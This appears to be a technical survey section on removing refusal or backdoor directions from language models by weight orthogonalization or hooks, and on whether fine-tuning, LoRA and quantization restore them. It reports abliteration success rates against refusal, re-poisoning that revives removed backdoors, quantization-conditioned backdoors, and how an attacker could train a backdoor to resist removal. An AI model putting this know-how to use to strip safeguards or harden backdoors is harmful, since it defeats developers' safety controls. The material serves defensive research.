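The experiments so far tested edited models without further training. But many owners of open models fine-tune them on their own data. The saved file has no constraint that keeps the weights from writing to the removed direction again, so the effect of fine-tuning on the edit depends on the gradients.

### How training writes the direction back

For an output matrix with output y = Wt, let g be the gradient of the training loss L with respect to y, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each coordinate of y. By the chain rule,

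∂L/∂W = g tᵀ

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces W by W − η g tᵀ. If W was orthogonalized beforehand, so that rᵀW = 0, its component along r after the step is

rᵀW_new = −η (rᵀg) tᵀ

This stays zero only if g has no component along r, which the edit does not ensure. Orthogonalization stops matrices from writing along r, but the matrices that read the residual stream keep their old weights. These are the query, key and value matrices of attention, the input matrix of each MLP, and the matrix used in the final conversion to token probabilities. Their outputs would still change if the residual stream had a component along r. The loss can therefore have a nonzero slope along r even where that component is zero, just as 3z has slope 3 at z = 0.

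Suppose r = (1, 0), t = (1, 2), g = (0.5, −1) and η = 0.1. One step changes the first row of W from zero to (−0.05, −0.1). When the layer next receives t, it writes −0.25 along r.

Later layers seem to be sensitive to what earlier ones write. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. There is also some evidence that fine-tuning favors the direction of a behavior it acts on. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that few-sample fine-tuning attacks changed the weights of unedited models 2.1 to 2.5 times as strongly along the refusal direction as along a random one.

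Many such steps can restore the behavior if the training examples reward it, because each example then pushes in the same direction along r. If the examples have nothing to do with the behavior, the pushes probably differ in sign from one example to the next and largely cancel.

A defender could also project r out of the matrices that read the stream. In a fully orthogonalized model the stream has no component along r, so this second edit leaves the outputs unchanged after an adjustment for the normalization gains. It would make rᵀg zero, and plain gradient descent would then keep r out of both the matrices that read the stream and those that write to it. This argument is purely algebraic, and it fails for the optimizer most people use, as the next example shows.

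### Training with a hook, and with LoRA

Suppose a hook removes the component along r from the matrix's output while the model trains. The rest of the model then sees (I − rrᵀ)Wt, and the gradient becomes

∂L/∂W = (I − rrᵀ) g tᵀ

Every column of this gradient is orthogonal to r, so plain gradient descent leaves an orthogonalized matrix orthogonalized. The same holds with momentum or weight decay, because momentum only adds up earlier gradients and weight decay only shrinks the matrix.

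Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. This changes the direction of the gradient's columns. With r = (0.6, 0.8), for example, a column of the projected gradient might be (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to r. Adam's first step scales both entries to size 1, giving (1, −1), which has a component of −0.2 along r. The hook cancels the effect of this component during training, but the effect appears when someone runs the saved weights without the hook. Orthogonalizing the matrices once more before saving gives the model used during training, apart from rounding.

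If the hook instead runs on the original backdoored weights, the projected gradient cannot change rᵀW. Under plain gradient descent, the component that carries the backdoor therefore stays at full strength, and it acts again once an operator switches the hook off.

The same algebra covers LoRA, which freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds, giving W + βBA, where β is a fixed scale. The gradient for B is β g (At)ᵀ, so its component along r is

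β (rᵀg)(At)ᵀ

which again is generally not zero. The low rank limits how many directions an adapter can write along, but r can be one of them. With a hook active, B starts at zero and stays orthogonal to r under plain gradient descent. Adam breaks this too, and replacing B by B − r(rᵀB) after training repairs it.

### Refusal returned while the edit stayed in place

The gradient argument predicts that training can write along r, but not how much. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) measured this on five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They permanently edited the weights in two ways. One edit removed refusal by weight orthogonalization, at full strength in the three Llama models and at a strength that varied by layer in Qwen3 14B and SOLAR 10.7B. The other shortened answers by strengthening what the output matrices write along a "brevity"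 direction.

They then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. The team estimates that about 0.1 percent of these, or roughly 260, are refusals. The other method, RLHF, used a separate reward model to score the model's own answers to prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model gave harmful answers low scores. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused.

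| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF | Original, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |

The refusal edit lost an average of 69 percent of its effect under SFT and 2 percent under RLHF. Glass and colleagues warn against reading this as a comparison of training methods, because the data and settings differed. The RLHF runs used one-tenth the learning rate and fewer than half as many steps. The edited models also seldom refused, so RLHF had few refusals to reinforce, whereas the SFT data included them.

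After SFT, the edited SOLAR still refused 17 points less than the unedited SOLAR. The edit looks completely reversed because SFT also made the unedited model refuse more often. The two models with layer-by-layer strengths lost the most of their edits. This could be due to the partial edit or to the models themselves, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

The brevity edit persisted through fine-tuning better than the refusal edit. It reduced average answer length from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens, and the average was 68.6 after SFT and 59.4 after RLHF. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edits to the training data, which contained little that contradicted short answers. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The three Llama models kept all of the effect, which is consistent with it, but SOLAR's answers returned to their original length under the same data. The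 team also did not report how SFT alone changes the length of an unedited model's answers. They note that a proper test would vary the share of opposing examples.

To find out whether SFT had simply reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues compared the attention and MLP output matrices before the edit (W_orig), after it (W_edit) and after training (W_ft). Their main measure is

ρ = (‖rᵀW_ft‖ − ‖rᵀW_edit‖) / (‖rᵀW_orig‖ − ‖rᵀW_edit‖)

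which is 0 if the matrix writes along r no more strongly than it did just after the edit, and 1 if it has regained its original strength. For the refusal edit after SFT, ρ averaged 0.010. No run of any kind reached 0.02.

A low ρ could mean that training left the direction alone, or that it wrote something there that differed from the original. The team therefore examined the update U = W_ft − W_edit directly. Relative to the original weights, the update was on average 2.9 times as large along r as along random directions, so training did act on the direction, as the gradient argument predicts. But what it wrote hardly resembled what the edit had removed. In the six runs with full orthogonalization, the cosine between rᵀU and rᵀW_orig averaged 0.071. The team also computed the fraction of the whole edit E = W_edit − W_orig that the update cancelled,

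rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. This was 0.09 percent on average and at most 0.79 percent. Across all 20 runs, the recovery of the behavior and the recovery of the weights had no significant correlation (0.23, p = 0.32).

Glass and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restored refusal by some other pathway and left the edit in place. The measurements clearly show that training did not restore the old weights, but they are weaker evidence that the old direction plays no part in the recovered behavior. A small row rᵀW can have a large effect if it aligns with the right inputs, and gradient steps add such rows, because each is a multiple of some tᵀ from the training data. Suppose the original row has length 1, and a harmful prompt produces a t of length 10 whose cosine with the row is 0.05. The matrix then writes 0.5 along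 r. A new row of length 0.02 parallel to t writes 0.2, so it produces 40 percent of the original signal with 2 percent of the original length. The new row would also be nearly orthogonal to the old one, as in the experiment.

Either measuring rᵀx in the tuned models on harmful prompts or removing r a second time and counting refusals would settle the question. Glass and colleagues did neither and acknowledge that they have not identified the new mechanism. They also didn't measure the embedding matrix. They guess that the edit would persist at least as well under LoRA, because an adapter has less freedom to change the weights, but they didn't test this.

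### Models trained to withstand ablation

Developers can also move a behavior off a direction on purpose. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, published in May, propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) to protect open models from abliteration. Each training step has four parts:

1. Estimate a refusal direction at every layer from harmful and safe responses.
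2. Abliterate each layer in turn, and keep the copy in which the edit makes harmful text most likely.
3. Compute the gradient that makes harmful text less likely in that copy.
4. Apply this gradient to the original weights, together with one that preserves safe refusals.

The gradient is computed on a model that lacks the direction, much as in training with a hook. What the model learns from each update has to work without the direction, so training favors other ways of producing the same behavior.

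Kuo and colleagues tested ART on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the Gemma model, abliteration got harmful answers to 93 percent of harmful prompts without ART and 49 percent with it. On the Llama model, ART reduced the rate from 99 to 65 percent. The test favored the attacker, since the team edited one layer at a time at three strengths and counted a prompt as broken if any of these edits worked (96 of them on the Llama model). However, with ART the Gemma model refused 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none. ART also gave the Llama model no protection against harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.8 percent of the time with ART and 76.6 percent without.

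These effects are smaller than those of the refusal training that Young cites, but they also show that training can make a behavior depend less on its difference-in-means direction. ART estimated a new direction at every step, so it did not need to know in advance which one an attacker would remove. An attacker who protected a backdoor this way would likewise not need to know which direction the defender would remove.

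The result is also relevant to a defender who fine-tunes with a hook active. If the training data still contain poisoned examples, training continues to reward the backdoor while the hook prevents the model from using direction r for it, so the model may learn the backdoor along directions that the hook does not affect.

### Relearning a removed backdoor

Kim and colleagues left further fine-tuning, re-poisoning, and the relearning of a removed backdoor to future work. Earlier, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argued that a backdoor's features can remain in a model even when the ASR is low after a defense, and proposed retuning the model as a test. It also described an attack that reactivates a suppressed backdoor by querying the model, with no further training.

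*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, preprint, November 2026) is the most relevant later test. It studies backdoors in LoRA adapters, where the defender has the clean base model and a suspect adapter. For each matrix that the adapter changes, the basic defense finds the direction along which a trigger most changes the adapter's output and projects it out of the B matrix. On standard benchmarks this cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 60.4 percent to 0. Fu and Gao then trained the cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, ASR was between 91.7 and 100 percent for most of the defenses tested, including NEEDLE. After two passes, it was 100 percent for every existing method.

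Their second theorem is the LoRA gradient argument given above. Projecting B leaves A unchanged, so triggered inputs still reach B and the gradient along the erased direction is not zero. Fu and Gao found a nonzero gradient along this direction in all 168 modified matrices of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was 27 to 31 times larger than the gradient along a random direction.

The gradient alone doesn't explain the speed, because a model that never had the backdoor also has gradients towards it. When the clean base model was trained on the same five examples, its ASR was 0 after the first pass and 100 percent after the second. The cleaned adapter therefore relearned the backdoor one pass sooner than the clean model learned it. Fu and Gao attribute this difference to the parts of the trigger's effect that a single projection leaves behind. When they repeated the projection six times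 on both factors of the adapter, cutting the remaining effect to about 12 percent of its original energy, ASR fell to 0 after the first pass but was still 100 percent after the second.

Removal alone can at best return the model to its clean state, and a clean model learns this backdoor from five examples in two passes. An adapter trained on benign data was more resistant, with an ASR of 41.7 percent after two passes. Fu and Gao therefore replaced the directions they had removed with directions from a benign adapter, which gave an ASR of 43.3 percent over 50 prompts and three random seeds. The same method had given 25.0 percent on 12 prompts, so differences between small tests in this work are weak evidence. The results also apply to edits of an adapter whose clean base model is available, whereas NEEDLE was designed for whole models without a clean base.

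Re-poisoning is a severe test but perhaps not the most useful one, because an attacker who can train the edited model on chosen examples could plant a new backdoor anyway. The more likely danger is that the owner keeps training on the dataset that contained the original poison. The comparison with refusal is discouraging here. In some models that had been edited to remove refusal, training data with about one refusal per thousand examples was enough to restore most of it.

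Fine-tuning on clean data probably carries a lower risk of restoring the backdoor, because ordinary examples don't train the model to connect the trigger with the attacker's output. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning and found a few directions that only the poisoned models used. Removing these directions cut ASR to almost zero, whereas further clean fine-tuning left at least 93 percent of the energy along them. Clean training may therefore do little to rebuild the directions once they have been removed. However, the paper found that the backdoor directions did little alone and relied on the ordinary directions around them, which remain after the edit.

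None of these studies fine-tuned an orthogonalized, formerly backdoored language model on clean data and then tested the trigger, which is the case most owners face. The experiment would take little compute, and a defender who knows the trigger should run it on their own model after each round of training.

### Keeping a hook after fine-tuning

A hook still sets the component along r to zero wherever it acts, no matter how much the model is trained. But training can change how the model uses r. If training has rebuilt the backdoor behavior along another direction, the hook removes a component that no longer matters for that behavior, and it may remove something useful that the model has since learned to store along r.

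Glass and colleagues did not test steering again along the old direction, but they expect it would not reverse the recovery they saw. They recommend hooks over weight edits where the serving software allows hooks, because an operator can recompute the direction after each round of training. The operator can also recompute the direction and repeat a weight edit, but only a hook is easy to undo if the new direction is bad.

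If ASR has risen since the edit, putting the old hook back on the tuned model also helps show why. If the hook lowers ASR, fine-tuning has made the weights write along r again, and orthogonalizing the matrices a second time should remove the backdoor. If ASR stays high, the defender needs a new direction, estimated from the tuned model's own responses with and without the trigger. A low cosine similarity between the new direction and r would be further evidence that the backdoor now uses a different direction.

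## Quantizing an edited model

Fine-tuning restores a removed behavior when the training data reward it. Quantization doesn't reward any behavior, but it changes almost every weight, including those that an edit adjusted to make rᵀW zero. It stores each weight as one of 16 values at 4 bits or 256 at 8 bits, usually evenly spaced. The quantizer divides each matrix into groups of weights, sets the spacing between values (the step size) for each group from the range of its weights, and rounds each weight to the nearest value. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit file. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that third parties often make such copies with a single command, so a defender who publishes edited weights may never test the version that most people run.

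### How much of the direction rounding puts back

Quantizing an orthogonalized matrix W′ gives W′ + E, where E is the rounding error. Since rᵀW′ = 0, the quantized matrix can write along r only through rᵀE.

Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of σ and the 16 values cover the range from −3σ to 3σ. The step size is then s = 6σ/15 = 0.4σ. *WUSH* (2025), a paper on quantization, models the rounding error of a weight as random noise spread evenly over one step. Such noise has a standard deviation of s/√12, here 0.12σ. Each entry of rᵀE adds up the errors in one column of the matrix, weighted by the coordinates of r. If the errors are independent of each other and of r, the variance of the sum is

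(s²/12) Σ rᵢ² = s²/12

because r has length 1. The leak is therefore about 0.12σ per column, however many dimensions the model has. At 8 bits the step is 6σ/255 and the leak about 0.007σ. Along a typical direction, the entries of rᵀW before the edit have a size of about σ, so 4-bit rounding puts back roughly 12 percent of that and 8-bit rounding less than 1 percent.

The leak should matter even less than these percentages suggest, because it isn't specifically aligned with the trigger. A backdoored matrix writes strongly along r when the row rᵀW lines up with the internal activations t of triggered prompts. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, this row has length 64σ. If a triggered t has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with the row, the original matrix writes 64σ × 10 × 0.3 = 192σ along r. The row rᵀE has a length of about 7.4σ and no particular relation to t, so it typically writes about 1.2σ.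 Even 64 such leaks, if independent, would add up to only about 9σ. This lack of alignment is the main difference from fine-tuning, which builds its new rows from the activations of the training examples.

### Why the edit survives when most values stay the same

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical coordinate of r has magnitude 1/64, so orthogonalization changes a typical weight by about σ/64, or 0.016σ. This is far less than the rounding step of 0.4σ, and it moves a weight across a rounding boundary with probability 0.016/0.4, or about 4 percent. The other 96 percent of the weights get the same 4-bit value with or without the edit, so the edit may seem to be mostly lost.

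A weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves by a whole step, about 26 times the intended change. Only 4 percent of weights cross one, so the average change matches the intended change. In one column, about 160 of the 4,096 weights move. Each changes the column's component along r by 0.4σ/64, and together they change it by about σ, the whole component that the edit had to remove. The rounding noise mostly averages out because all these changes push in the same direction.

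The independence assumption can fail in several ways. The leak depends on the step, and one very large weight widens the step for its whole group. If the range had to cover ±12σ, the 4-bit leak would be 0.46σ. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found a similar problem in rounded activations. When a whole tensor shared one scale, a few outlier channels gave Qwen 2.5 7B more than four times the total error of Mistral 7B and eight times the error along the refusal direction. Kaya's default format limits such damage by giving each group of 64 weights its own scale.

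Calibrated quantizers choose the rounded values using sample inputs. GPTQ, also known as OPTQ, rounds the weights of a row one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. For a row w, rounded values q and calibration inputs X, *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) proves that the output error is

‖Xw − Xq‖² = Σⱼ |wⱼ − qⱼ|² ‖PⱼXⱼ‖²

where wⱼ is the weight just before its rounding, Xⱼ holds the values of input coordinate j, and Pⱼ removes whatever the later coordinates can reproduce. An error in one weight does little harm if later weights can make up for it, but they do so only on inputs like those in X. If the calibration text lacks the trigger, the compensation may fail on triggered activations, and the leak there could exceed the estimate. Adding triggered prompts to the calibration set should help, since the quantizer would then try to preserve the edited matrix's zero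 output along r on those prompts too.

An attacker can deliberately break the assumption by preparing the weights for rounding. In a quantization-conditioned backdoor, the full-precision model behaves normally and the malicious behavior appears only in the quantized copy, with no trigger in the prompt. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) found that quantization errors in the layer outputs of such models were larger and more concentrated in a few directions than in clean models.

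### What happened to unlearned models

The best-known case of quantization undoing an edit comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen data. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) tested unlearning methods on the MUSE benchmark, where models must forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The methods raise the model's loss on this text or treat it as a bad answer, and each was tested with and without a second objective that preserves other abilities. At full precision, models trained with the second objective kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after 4-bit rounding they kept 83 percent. Results at 8 bits were close to those at full precision. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ, another calibrated method, did no better than plain rounding.

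Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning uses small learning rates to protect other abilities, so most weights stay in the same rounding interval. The quantized unlearned model is then nearly identical to the quantized original. By this argument alone, quantization would also undo a projection, which leaves 96 percent of the 4-bit values unchanged.

Later work has not reproduced the failure consistently. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from about 13 to 54 percent on the news articles, but its baseline scores match the earlier ones to the decimal, so they are probably not independent evidence. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) ran its own baselines on Llama 2 7B, and no memorization score rose by more than 1.4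 points after 4-bit rounding. Several of these baselines had forgotten little, so there was little to restore. The table shows how closely the models reproduced the Harry Potter text. Lower is better, and the original models scored almost 100. Both methods include the KL-based objective (KLR) that preserves other abilities.

| Experiment | Unlearning method | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
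| Zhang and colleagues | Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Negative preference | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| Abitante and colleagues, all weights trained | Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Abitante and colleagues, all weights trained | Negative preference | 51.4 | 38.7 |
| Abitante and colleagues, LoRA | Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Abitante and colleagues, LoRA | Negative preference | 16.8 | 17.0 |

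The LoRA rows are the closest comparison to weight orthogonalization because both methods make low-rank changes. Abitante and colleagues merged the adapters into the weights before rounding, and the forgetting survived. They credit the larger learning rates that LoRA allows, which produce changes big enough to cross rounding boundaries. Low-rank changes also have the advantage, described above, that many small shifts add up along the same direction. Ordinary unlearning may rely on many small, unrelated changes, each too weak to stand out from the rounding noise. This would explain the different outcomes, but none of these experiments tested it.

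Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that unlearning settles in a sharp minimum. If the weights W move by ΔW, the loss L changes by approximately

gᵀΔW + ½ ΔWᵀHΔW

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. When the curvature in H is large, even an undirected error of rounding size can push the model out of the small region where it has forgotten. They visualized the loss around one unlearned model and found that it rose much more steeply for the forgotten data than for the retained data. Training with simulated rounding helped. For gradient ascent with the KL-based objective, the model's 4-bit score on questions about the forgotten articles fell from 50.9 to 33.0, though its score on retained articles also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9.

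A projection does not depend on finding such a region, because it removes the matrix's component along r regardless of the shape of the loss nearby. An edit tuned to only just meet a limit on refusals or KL divergence could be more fragile.

Unlearning can also survive quantization. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method whose verbatim score on the news articles rose by 4.7 points to 5.8 after 4-bit rounding. That is still well below the 20.1 of a 4-bit model retrained without those articles.

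### Refusal after ordinary quantization

Kaya's experiments on unedited models test whether rounding error behaves like random noise. When Kaya forced the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content in 24.2 percent of cases at 4 bits, compared with 18.0 percent at full precision. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied less often at 4 bits, with 34.8 percent compared with 45.0 percent at full precision. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

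Kaya then replaced the real rounding error with others of the same size, made by shuffling its entries or drawing Gaussian noise. Six replacements shifted the results by an average of only +0.4 points in Qwen2.5 and −1.1 points in Llama. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated shift, and scaling the error changed behavior almost in proportion. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error, not just its size.

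This does not necessarily contradict the independence assumption. In Llama, single replacements shifted compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and most of these shifts would probably also have reversed if the error's sign had been reversed. The real rounding error could be another arbitrary draw with an unusually large effect, although its shift of −10.3 points lies outside the range of the six replacements. Either way, the error in an edited model is fixed once the quantized copy exists, so it acts the same way on every prompt, and the estimate of 0.12σ gives only its typical size.

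The activations fit this view. Under a forced start, 4-bit rounding lowered Qwen2.5's average component along the refusal direction by 0.80, but one of the Gaussian replacements lowered it by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. A defender therefore cannot judge a quantized copy from the component along r alone. These models could still write along the refusal direction, so errors in any layer could change how strongly they wrote along it. Full orthogonalization removes this ability except through rᵀE.

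The shifts also depended on the 4-bit format. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5 but not the one in Llama, and Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format, caused no shift in either model. No 8-bit copy shifted a rate significantly after correction for multiple tests, which is consistent with the much smaller leak expected at 8 bits.

### Measurements of edited models

Nobody appears to have published attack success rates for an orthogonalized, formerly backdoored language model before and after quantization. The evidence on abliterated models is also limited. Young ran the larger models only in 16-bit precision. *The most-jailbroken open Gemma 4 model*, by a practitioner called gustipardo, compared three Gemma 4 models with their abliterated versions, but loaded all six at 4 bits. Abliteration had the largest effect on a model small enough to run on a phone, so the edit clearly had some effect after quantization,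 but how much quantization weakened it is unknown.

Edits that plant backdoors offer indirect evidence on whether defensive edits survive quantization. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found that one such backdoor edit to a vision-language model kept an ASR of 96 percent at 4 bits, while quantization made some other edited models useless. A defender also cannot count on quantization alone to remove a backdoor, since *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found ASR above 90 percent in backdoored image classifiers at both 8 and 4 bits.

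The missing experiment would compare the original and edited models, each at full precision and quantized. It needs the quantized original because quantization changes behavior even without an edit. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised refusals of safe prompts by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and lowered them by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Without the quantized original, a defender testing a refusal backdoor could mistake such a change for the return of the backdoor.

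She should also compare overall rates, because Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the judged label of 3 to 10 percent of prompts without significantly changing the totals. A check on general quality can't replace this comparison, because in Llama even an error half the size of the real one made the model 5.8 points less compliant while hardly affecting the likelihood of ordinary text.

### The order of editing and quantizing

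The simplest order is to edit first and then quantize, which is also the order the rounding estimate assumes. The same full-precision edited model can be quantized to every format, but each quantized copy has a different rounding error E and must be tested separately. As a first check, the defender can compute rᵀ(W′ + E) for each matrix and compare its length with that of rᵀW. At 4 bits, the ratio should be around 0.12 or lower if the assumptions hold. A much higher ratio suggests outliers or structure in the error.

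If the defender quantizes first and then adds a hook to the matrix's output, the hook removes the leak along with everything else that the matrix writes along r. This order gives the most complete removal, but the hook must run for every token. The defender can probably take the direction from the full-precision model. According to Kaya, *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that refusal directions before and after quantization had a cosine similarity above 0.99. But both of its quantizers used 8 bits, so at 4 bits the defender should estimate the direction again.

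*ReQOR* shows how to store such a correction beside the quantized weights. For a layer with full-precision output F(z) and quantized output Q(z), it computes

Q(z) + BBᵀ(F(z) − Q(z))

where the columns of B are the directions along which the two outputs differ most on harmless prompts. A small adapter does this without the full-precision model. If F is an orthogonalized matrix and B contains only r, then F(z) has no component along r, and the formula becomes Q(z) − r(rᵀQ(z)), the same result as a hook on the quantized output.

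Seo and colleagues designed the method to counter quantization-conditioned backdoors, which a defender cannot find by comparing activations at full precision because the behavior is absent there. In one of their attacks on Qwen2.5 3B, the quantized model inserted the attacker's content into 76.4 percent of responses, and a correction with 32 directions per layer reduced this to 0. The correction added about 3.2 percent to the memory used. It was less effective on a jailbreak attack against Gemma 2 2B, leaving an ASR of 9.8 percent, compared with 1.6 percent when the correction used all the directions observed.

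Quantizing before editing is the riskiest order, although someone who has only a 4-bit file may have no other choice. The software can expand the weights to 16 bits and orthogonalize them exactly, but rounding them back to 4 bits almost entirely cancels the edit. A typical change of 0.016σ is far too small to cross the nearest rounding boundary, 0.2σ away, so nearly every weight returns to its old value. The argument of Zhang and colleagues applies in full here. The weights start exactly on the allowed values instead of at random places between them, so the averaging that protects an edit made before quantization is absent. At 8 bits the boundary is only 0.012σ away, so part of the edit survives in distorted form.

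Keeping the edit separate from the quantized weights avoids the problem. The edit is the matrix −r(rᵀW_Q), where W_Q is the quantized matrix. The defender can store it as two 16-bit vectors in a rank-one LoRA adapter. Heretic keeps its edits in adapters during its search and merges them only for export. If the serving software runs the adapter unmerged on top of the 4-bit weights, their combined output has no component along r beyond 16-bit rounding error.

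## Running hooks and edited weights in production

Hooks and adapters left unmerged on top of quantized weights add work to every token, while an edit merged into the weights adds none. The extra arithmetic is tiny, but serving software can still make it slow.

### The arithmetic

Directional ablation computes x − r(rᵀx). In a model with d dimensions, the product rᵀx takes d multiply-adds and the subtraction takes another d, so each write to the residual stream costs 2d. With d = 4,096 and 32 layers that write twice each, this comes to

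64 × 2 × 4,096 = 524,288

or about 0.5 million multiply-adds per token. An 8-billion-parameter model uses nearly every weight once per token, which takes about 8 billion multiply-adds. The hook therefore adds less than 0.01 percent. An edited checkpoint has matrices of the same shape as the original's, so it adds nothing.

Hooks that depend on the input in more complicated ways can require much more computation. Zhu and Khalili point out that a quadratic probe with a full matrix needs on the order of d² operations wherever it steers the residual stream. Here that is 16.8 million operations per write, and 64 writes would add about 13 percent to the model's own arithmetic. Limiting the matrix to a low rank R reduces the number of operations to the order of Rd.

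### Measured overheads

In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown from a steering tool built on vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving language models. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers on an A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory. The batch tests used continuous batching, which fills each forward pass with tokens from waiting requests. The steering vectors were all zeros, so output lengths stayed the same. The table shows tokens per second.

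| Load | No steering | One layer | All 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, up to 128 tokens | 10,248 | 9,194 | 8,991 |
| Batch, up to 2,048 tokens | 7,563 | 7,244 | 7,074 |
| Single request, up to 128 tokens | 67.8 | 60.6 | 53.3 |
| Single request, up to 2,048 tokens | 67.8 | 58.6 | 56.8 |

Steering every layer reduced throughput by 12.3 percent in short batches and 6.5 percent in long ones. These losses are thousands of times larger than expected from the arithmetic alone. In short batches, steering a single layer reduced throughput by 10.3 percent, so most of the loss came from running any hook at all.

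In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) got lower overheads by compiling hooks into vLLM's own execution. They used two 80 GB A100 GPUs (eight for their largest model) and sent 250 prompts at once, which kept the batches as full as the engine allowed. Each request had 512 input and 128 output tokens. Across nine applications and four models, throughput fell by an average of 1.84 percent. The application with the highest overhead was steering along a single direction after the MLP of every layer, modeled on the refusal work of Arditi and colleagues. Full ablation also acts after attention, so it would probably add somewhat more overhead.

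They also compared ways of running hooks on Llama 3.1 8B. The rows below cover slightly different sets of hooks, and each change is relative to the same system without hooks.

| How the hook runs | Delay between tokens | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled into the engine (OrigaMI) | up to +8% | up to −6% |
| Between compiled pieces (EasySteer, split mode) | up to +68% | up to −39% |
| Uncompiled (EasySteer, eager mode) | +148% to +510% | −56% to −82% |
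| Research libraries (NNsight, TransformerLens) | +154% to +494% | −85% to −99.8% |

The uncompiled EasySteer figures are far worse than those Xu and colleagues reported for their own tool, possibly because the baselines differed. Blum and colleagues compared against vLLM with compiled execution on. Xu and colleagues' baseline may have been uncompiled, since their unsteered model produced only 67.8 tokens per second for a single request, which is slow for its size. A hook adds proportionally less overhead to an engine that is already slow.

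### Why a small hook can be slow

vLLM records the GPU operations of a forward pass once, as a CUDA graph, and then replays them without involving the CPU. A hook written in Python needs the CPU every time it acts, so it cannot run during a replay. The engine has to fall back on eager mode, in which the CPU launches each operation separately. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* gives an example: this 2026 paper's vLLM code turns on eager mode just to read the activations of one layer.

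The solution is to write the hook as a GPU operation and record it with the rest of the graph. OrigaMI does this, and *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for vLLM that does the same. The plug-in still accepts ordinary PyTorch hooks, but only in eager mode.

Even a compiled hook can interfere with other optimizations. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built hooks that copy activations without changing them, with 0.4 to 6.8 percent overhead in offline batches. When a hook sat between two operations that the compiler would normally merge, the engine had to store the intermediate result at lower precision, which slightly changed the model's output. Hooks at most positions left the output identical to the last bit.

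A hook can also miss part of the residual stream. vLLM stores the stream as two separate tensors, so the steering code in *VERS* (2026) edits their sum. A hook that cleaned only one tensor would leave the other's component along r in place. A defender might then mistakenly attribute the failure to the direction rather than the hook.

Requests with different settings can still share a batch. The engine puts the tokens of all requests into one tensor with a row for each token, and a hook can use a different strength m for each row:

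x′ = x − m r(rᵀx)

Setting m to 1 protects a row, and 0 leaves it unchanged. OrigaMI stores these values in a table with one bit for each pair of request and application. The engine refills the table before every forward pass without changing the recorded graph.

Hooks and weight edits can also slow speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model's next-token distribution is q and the main model's is p, the standard method accepts a proposed token with probability Σ min(p(w), q(w)). A hook or weight edit that changes p can lower this rate by at most √(KL/2) on average if q stays the same, where KL is the divergence between the original and changed p. Kim and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.03 for NEEDLE on Gemma, which limits the drop to 12 percentage points, and the real drop is probably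 smaller.

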